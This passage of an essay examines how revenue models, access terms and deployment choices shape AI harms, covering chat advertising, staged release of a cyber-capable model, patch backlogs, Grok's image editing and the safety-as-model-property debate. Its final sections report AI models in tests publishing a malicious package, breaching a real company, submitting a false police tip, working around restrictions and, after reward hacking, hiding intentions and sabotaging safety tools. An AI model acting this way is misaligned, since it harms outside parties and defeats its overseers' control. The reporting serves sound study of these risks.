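Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. After adjusting for exposure, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the argument reached, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Covert mentions had a median length of 54 words, within conversations about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

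This fits the gap between experiments and everyday life described in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Outside studies, where AI can persuade people only if they enter a conversation with it, Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion.

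The result is less reassuring for hidden sponsorship, because a shopper who asks which laptop to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so the sponsor does not have to wait for an opening. Velez and colleagues' side experiment supports this. When they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to favour it, opinion moved by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as under covert persuasion. A sponsor also needs to influence only one purchase, whereas a political campaign needs the change of mind to last until election day.

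In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, hidden promotion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 14 percentage points compared with showing those books first. If that effect carried over to ordinary shopping, someone who asked for ten recommendations a year would buy one or two sponsored products they would not otherwise have chosen. The effect may not carry over, because people probably think harder about buying a laptop than about choosing a free e-book.

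The risk of discovery gives companies some reason to hold back from covert steering. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the covert group found the assistant more biased and were 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it, although they did not measurably use it less during the trial. Steering also has to appear in the answers, so outsiders can look for it, but this is harder when answers vary with each user's past conversations.

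### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements appear to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans or those for businesses and schools. The company promises that advertisements do not influence answers and that advertisers do not see conversations. According to the same page, Free users can also turn advertisements off in return for fewer daily messages. Ji and colleagues report that by the end of August, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

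Anthropic, by contrast, promises in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will carry no advertising, including sponsored links beside a conversation, because the company wants it to act unambiguously in users' interests. The television campaign described in Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) makes the absence of advertising a selling point. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to keep the promise for as long as customers care about avoiding ads.

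Google shows labelled ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. The same month, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported a new privacy policy that lets information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive influence which ads appear. Google may also bring ads to its separate Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company was hiring a director to build advertising that draws on several messages in a chat.

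*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that the large platforms have so far mostly kept to clearly labelled advertisements, separate from the answer. A similar form of advertising hardly changed choices in the book experiment. The 61% result does not describe OpenAI's and Google's products if they keep commercial instructions out of the model that writes the answer. The experiment also shows how much they could gain by dropping that separation, which would require only a change of instructions.

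Companies have changed their minds about chat advertising before. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry had earlier called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". A law would bind all companies. Ji and colleagues mention one proposal, Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors in the United States.

### The case for public models

If revenue leads companies to deploy AI in harmful forms, an obvious remedy is a provider that doesn't need revenue. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay published in August 2026 on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, argues that people often blame AI for problems of ownership and incentive. It classifies factual errors as a technological problem, and the questions of who pays for electricity and whether publishers lose income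 as problems of capitalism.

The essay gives a hypothetical example of an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients for longer, or managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. According to the essay, market incentives determine which happens.

Its example of an alternative is Apertus, a language model built by Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres. They trained it on data they had checked for permission to use, with existing public computers and hydropower. They have no advertisers and no reason to prolong users' conversations.

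The division between technology and capitalism is less clear than the essay suggests. It classes sycophancy as technological, but also says that companies choose to train models that please users. That choice is partly commercial, as the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update show. A publicly owned clinic would also face the doctor's dilemma. If it had a fixed budget and a long waiting list, it would be tempted to give each doctor more patients, and that might even be better for the people waiting.

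Public provision has also failed expensively. England's National Programme for IT, begun in 2002, was meant to give patients electronic records across the health service. When the government announced in 2011 that it would dismantle the programme, the expected cost had passed £11 billion and many hospitals still lacked the promised systems. A company that delivers so little usually loses its customers, but patients cannot easily take their records to another health service.

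Australia's Robodebt scheme had no advertisers or shareholders, but it did harm because its mandate was wrong. From the mid-2010s, the government used software to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits, and it expected large savings. The software used simple arithmetic, spreading a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months and then lost their job would seem to have earned 1,000 every fortnight all year, including while they were claiming benefits. The government pursued more than 400,000 people for debts it later accepted were unlawful.

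A public model also has to be good enough for people to want it. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared in September 2025, and keeping up would require repeated spending that voters may prefer to put into hospitals. It could still be useful, for example in schools and public offices that need a model they can inspect. But a public assistant that most people ignore puts little pressure on the companies whose products they use instead.

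### Whether early forms persist

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in changing a technology's course. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British inquiry into the motor car that identified dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem. Nobody could then have known enough about suburbs, smog or traffic deaths to justify rules against them. He advised preferring technologies that people can still change cheaply if they discover a mistake.

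Software often meets that condition. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, and X replaced the rule behind Community Notes in 2022. The difficulty comes from the business and user habits that develop around the software. A company that earns $1 billion a year from advertising has staff, customers and investors who depend on that business. On X, people who turned off the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had led them to.

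The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument that a poor early choice can last. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the standard keyboard to the 1870s, when its layout helped stop a typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Typists learned that layout, so offices bought machines that used it, and typing schools taught what offices had. The layout stayed in use after the jamming problem disappeared. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak, became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

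Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and noted that Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on such studies, had a financial interest in the result and may have been involved in the study. A better-controlled government study in 1956 found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was not worth the cost, and later research found that the layout had at most a small advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had beaten many rival layouts in open competition.

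The ten-day figure is a problem for David's argument even if it is correct. An employer could have retrained its own typists, recovered the cost in two weeks and had faster typing from then on, without waiting for anyone else to switch, and some employers would surely have noticed. A bad standard is much more likely to last when nobody can gain by switching on their own. Liebowitz and Margolis's rebuttal weakens the keyboard as an example, but it does not show that such traps never occur.

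TikTok is a better example than the keyboard, because the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study knew of an alternative they preferred but could not reach it individually. Assistants seem easier to leave, since a person can switch to a rival today without being worse off if their friends stay behind. Memory may change this, because an assistant that has years of someone's conversations is hard to replace unless the user can take the record along. A rule requiring companies to let people export those records would be much easier to introduce now than after companies have built their business on keeping them.

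Some forms have also lasted even though a more profitable one was available, which a determinist has to explain. Wikipedia has run on donations, without advertising, since 2001 and remains among the most visited websites in the world. It is relatively easy to fund this way because volunteers write the articles and showing a page costs almost nothing. Each answer from a language model costs money, so a free assistant funded the same way would need much larger donations.

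### Drift without a misaligned system

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument about competition from products to institutions. It claims that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system pursued its own goals against them.

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do that work more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge falls behind one that doesn't, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens. Each step might look reasonable to whoever takes it, but the losses of human influence reinforce each other, because wealthy AI-run companies can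 shape the laws that would restrain them.

In the simple model of revenue, hours of use, subscribers and a mandate from voters all depend on people, which is why even the worst design in the table did its users some good. That could change if a company sold mainly to other automated companies, because its revenue formula would have no term that depends on people.

One objection is that people can keep power without being useful as workers. Pensioners do little paid work but have a lot of influence in most democracies, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting and property rights depend on a state that still has reasons to respect them. They compare the danger to that in oil-rich states, whose governments often neglect citizens they do not need to tax.

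Norway, however, is an oil state whose government has remained accountable to voters. Its democracy was already well established when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and the persistence of those earlier institutions protected people. But Norway's government still needs most of its citizens to work, so its history cannot show whether the same institutions would survive if it no longer needed their work.

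## Who gets access to a powerful model, and with what safeguards

A model's developer has to decide who may use it and for what, no matter who pays for it. This decision can matter a lot in computer security, because people have to find a flaw in a program before they can either repair or exploit it. A model that is good at finding flaws can therefore make software safer or more dangerous, depending on who uses it.

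Developers have several kinds of access terms to choose from, and often combine them.

| Access terms | What they permit | What they prevent, and where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A few users start early, so defenders get a head start | Keep the model from attackers, but only until wider release or until a rival catches up |
| Vetted users | People with a known identity and purpose get fuller use | Shut out most attackers, along with small organisations that nobody has vetted |
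| Filters that block or reroute requests | Everyone can use the model for most things | Stop most dangerous requests, but miss some and catch many harmless ones |
| Open weights | Anyone can run, adapt and keep the model privately | Prevent very little, because the developer can't monitor use, ban a user or withdraw the model |

None of these terms prevents harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it, before any release.

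### One model under two names

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not put it on sale. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. The aim was to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The programme began with about 50 partners, which had found more than 10,000 flaws by June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

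On 9 June, Anthropic released two more models. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

The main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous use. When a classifier flags a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic, this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and assumed that Fable 5 would behave similarly, because the two share a model.

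Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are close to an ideal matched comparison, though their weights may not be identical. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that some of Fable 5's defences involve training the model to decline dangerous requests, but doesn't say whether Mythos 5 had the same training. Even so, the difference in what users can do is very large. With the classifiers set to block requests instead of rerouting them, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, while Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Nobody tried to get around the classifiers in those tests, so the results show how the safeguards work against an ordinary user but not against a determined one.

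The filters also flag legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately cautious at launch and expected to reroute some genuine security and scientific questions. This is hard to avoid when attacks are rare. In an invented example, 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 4% of the harmless sessions. It would reroute about 40,000 harmless sessions, over 400 for every attack it caught. Sending those users to a weaker model disrupts their work less than refusing to answer, so the company can use a more sensitive filter.

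Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report, so the breach probably gave attackers little extra help.

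The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model almost at once, and that doing so hurts the people who rely on it. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, while a defender running an open-weight model would still have had access to that model.

Anthropic has since widened the vetted group. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and divided access into three tiers.

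### Why repair lags behind discovery

Restricting a model to defenders is useful only if they fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table gives the figures for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
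| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to the people who maintain each project. Not all of these had been confirmed, so some may be false alarms.

A widely quoted count of fixed flaws is lower than Anthropic's 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Garrity included only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they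 replied. Maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws they received by Garrity's count, or about 12% by Anthropic's.

Repair is slow but hasn't stopped, though its apparent pace also depends on which count is used. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity argues that repair has nearly stalled, because the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between early September and November. But Anthropic's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 reported for September in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). At roughly 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have.

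*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first figures in May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. That share has since doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws has tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

A model can produce candidate flaws as fast as someone pays for computing power, but much of the work that follows needs people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already reported it. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. In its May update, Anthropic identified the shortage of people to do this work as the bottleneck. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*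 (2026). Some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Sending maintainers unchecked reports shifts some of the checking to them. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed most of 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

KIberblick, a much smaller project, runs its own AI search for flaws and verifies each one before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. KIberblick has an interest in presenting its method well, and 120 reports spread over 15 projects strain maintainers far less than thousands do. Still, the way people check and report an AI system's findings seems to affect how many lead to repairs.

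AI can write patches too, but that has not removed the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. The sample was small and the flaws were difficult, and newer models may do better.

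Garrity doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have used. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and its count leaves out any flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. The low number of attacks could mean that the flaws were never much use to attackers, or that defenders found them first. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

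### Grok's image editor in public replies

Access also matters for image editing, where the person at risk is usually someone in a photograph. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread without the consent of the person pictured. Many users asked it to show women in bikinis or less.

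The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine of those days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. In the nine days before that, Grok had posted about 300,000 images in total.

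The two estimates differ partly because the campaign group used a broad definition, which included swimwear, and counted men as well as women. It also didn't check what users had asked for, so its total includes pictures of invented people and of users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. Either way, the number of people affected without their consent was probably very large.

Similar technology was already available elsewhere. WIRED had reported in December that some people were using Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures. Those users had to upload a photo to a private chat, and anyone who wanted others to see the result had to share it themselves. There were also websites built for undressing people in photos. Bloomberg reported an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that Grok's account produced about 6,700 sexually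 suggestive or undressing images an hour during one day in early January. The five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The ratio of about 85 to 1 is rough because the Grok figure includes pictures that were only suggestive.

People have to seek out a website that undresses people in photos, and they often have to pay to use it. X showed a free version to everyone who read a thread, and each picture showed other users what they could request. The interface and access terms were therefore a large part of the reason so many of these pictures appeared on X.

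On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies, and the New York Times found that the number of images fell sharply. The change restricted who could use Grok in public replies but not what it could do, and its separate app and website remained free. The drop is fairly good evidence that free access in replies had driven the number of public images. It is weaker evidence about the total number of images, since some users may have moved to the app, where outsiders could not count their images.

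Five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user had paid. The safeguard was incomplete. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. These rivals differ from Grok in both their models and their filters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deployment form.

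An amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. When the European Parliament announced the agreement in May, it said the ban would cover systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such images, as well as those made to produce them. A rule covering only apps advertised for undressing people would have missed Grok, which is a general assistant. The ban applies to every company that sells in the EU, but regulators can't recall an image model that people have already downloaded.

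### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can achieve by restricting access to their own. Once an open-weight model can do what Mythos Preview did in April, Anthropic can no longer control who has that ability through its access terms. How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones depends on what researchers measure.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
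|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The October figure comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. It found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on an index of cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The May figure is the average for the most capable open-weight models since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, 93 days behind.

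In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and in the simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to have narrowed. Epoch's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

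A single number can also hide large differences between skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Open-weight models are cheaper to run for the same level of performance. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

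Open-weight developers can stage their releases too. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, and Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that it delayed publishing the weights so it could complete safety work. Staging can give people more time to prepare, but once the weights are published, safeguards that depend on the developer running the model don't apply to copies run by others. Refusal training remains in the published model, although AISI says people with the weights can often undo it easily. Some developers also do little refusal training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

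### What a delay of six or seven months is worth

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren argues that restricting models like Mythos has become pointless because governments can no longer expect to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. This is probably right over a few years. But organisations can do a good deal in six months, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

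If the lag stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight developers might take longer to match it.

Anthropic's November count covers almost seven months of Glasswing, so it gives a rough idea of what one such delay can achieve. Maintainers patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them in that time. That share may understate the benefit of the delay, since Anthropic sends the most serious flaws first and many reports were only weeks old. But it may also overstate the benefit, because users aren't protected until they install the patch. Moody's, the credit rating agency, found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

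The benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of repairs. Suppose a company's systems contain ten serious flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and that each has the same independent chance of being repaired before attackers get a capable model. (The example is invented.)

| Chance that each flaw is repaired | Chance that all ten are repaired |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
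| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, repairing half the flaws barely protects the company. But many attacks need several flaws in sequence, and repairing any one of them stops the attack. If the defender has a 50% chance of repairing each flaw, an attack that needs three would fail 87.5% of the time. A short delay therefore helps most where systems have several layers of defence. Organisations can also use the time to make backups, separate their networks and watch for intruders, which helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

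The delay can also be seen as a lead for defenders. By the time an open-weight model matches April's Mythos Preview, closed models will have improved, and defenders with access to them can look for flaws that the open-weight model would miss. The lead lasts as long as the delay does, but only organisations with access to the closed models have it. A small hospital that no developer has vetted may have to rely on an open-weight model, so it would benefit from the same release that helps its attackers.

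Closed developers may be able to lengthen open-weight developers' lag a little. Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Blocking distillation would slow open-weight developers down if they depend heavily on it, but not if they can make most of the same progress without it.

Fixing a security flaw can briefly help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it as an update, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from such fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker working from a published fix doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws, so keeping the best models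 closed offers little protection, and getting updates to users sooner would help more.

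## When the model itself decides the outcome

Filters, vetting and staged release mostly guard against people who would misuse a model. In 2026, several models caused harm that nobody had asked for. Those incidents are relevant to an older dispute about whether safety is a property of a model.

### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that nobody can judge a model's safety without first specifying how people will use it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

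1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on its context, such as who uses it, for what purpose and together with what else.
2. The model usually lacks that context, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
3. A safeguard inside a model can act only on what the model has in front of it. (The essay takes this for granted.)
4. Such a safeguard will therefore miss many harmful uses or refuse many harmless ones.
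5. So work on models alone cannot make AI safe, and defences against misuse should lie mainly outside them.

Their clearest example is phishing. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never receives. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for an email urging a colleague to click a link before a deadline, and 10 of them are phishing. If the requests all read alike, a model that refuses 90% of the phishers will also refuse 90% of everyone else, turning away 891 honest users to stop 9 attackers. A more capable model would do no better, but an email scanner would because it can check the link.

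The trade-off is less severe when a request's purpose is clear from its text. Claude Fable 5's filters, for example, are outside the model but process the same text, and in Anthropic's tests they stopped offensive hacking without rerouting most ordinary work. The second premise therefore holds much more for some kinds of misuse than for others.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model can't detect whether the person pictured agreed. They still think it is worthwhile for a model to refuse to generate any nudes, since users lose far less from that than they would if it refused to write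 any emails.

Sometimes, though, the model does have the context, but this helps only if the model or its filters act on it. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok's image editor told it that the people in the photos had not consented, and it complied with most of the requests anyway.

The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task its developers intended. In those cases nobody is hiding the context, so the second premise is much weaker.

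### Where to intervene

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place for a measure requires judging each harm separately rather than applying a blanket rule. For example, a fix in the model reaches every product that uses it, but a fix in one product can draw on information available only there.

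The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models has some use, and Cullen agrees with many of their points. The two sides still disagree about how common the exceptions are.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their view to models that act against their users' wishes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system will have to prove reliable in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a badly misaligned system is unlikely to be given important tasks. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* makes a similar argument using the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Such a system can do nothing worse than give the wrong label, however capable the model inside it is.

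The hot dog system is safe because it can do almost nothing. An agent that fixes software or books travel must be able to act on other people's systems, so its tendencies matter. Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher, predicted in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026) that within a couple of years some agents could have capabilities that nobody can effectively constrain. If so, a restrictive product design would eventually stop working as a safeguard.

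### Harm before any product exists

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. Anthropic describes what followed in a September 2026 assessment. Mythos 5 needed an email address, but signing up for one required a phone number. It looked for ways to buy a number, including payment-service credentials and cryptocurrency, but failed, so it used a free disposable email service to open an account on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

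Anthropic found four such incidents, involving four models, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

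On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further incidents in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says these incidents had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

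The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

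Other cases arose while staff were using Claude for their own work. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

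Other developers' models have caused similar problems. Benton mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, although Google says Gemini stopped each time.

None of these incidents required a customer, an advertiser or a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. Better product design would not address the risk from internal use.

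### Models that discount the evidence

Unlike a model writing a phishing email, which lacks context, Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that its environment was real. It still wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs from the environment one at a time, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to think the outputs came from a real system.

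Anthropic also restarted the run from various points with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents, went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. More context would therefore have protected people much better from Opus 4.7 than from Mythos 5.

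In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The deployment form stayed the same and the model changed. Before acting, the models always wrote that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it in a separate test.

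Dispositions like these can also spread from one kind of behaviour to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told an experimental model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real tasks used in Claude's development. The model learned to cheat and, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools without being trained to do so.

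The paper also suggests that a model's bad disposition may not show in every product built on it. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that sold only a chatbot might never have seen the problem, while one that built a coding agent on the same model would have had it in its product. The remedies that worked all changed how the researchers trained the model.

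### Internet access as a deployment choice

A defender of the deployment view can still attribute these incidents to deployment, because somebody connected the models to the internet, wrote their instructions and turned off their safeguards. On this view, such choices give a test a deployment form even if it has no customers.

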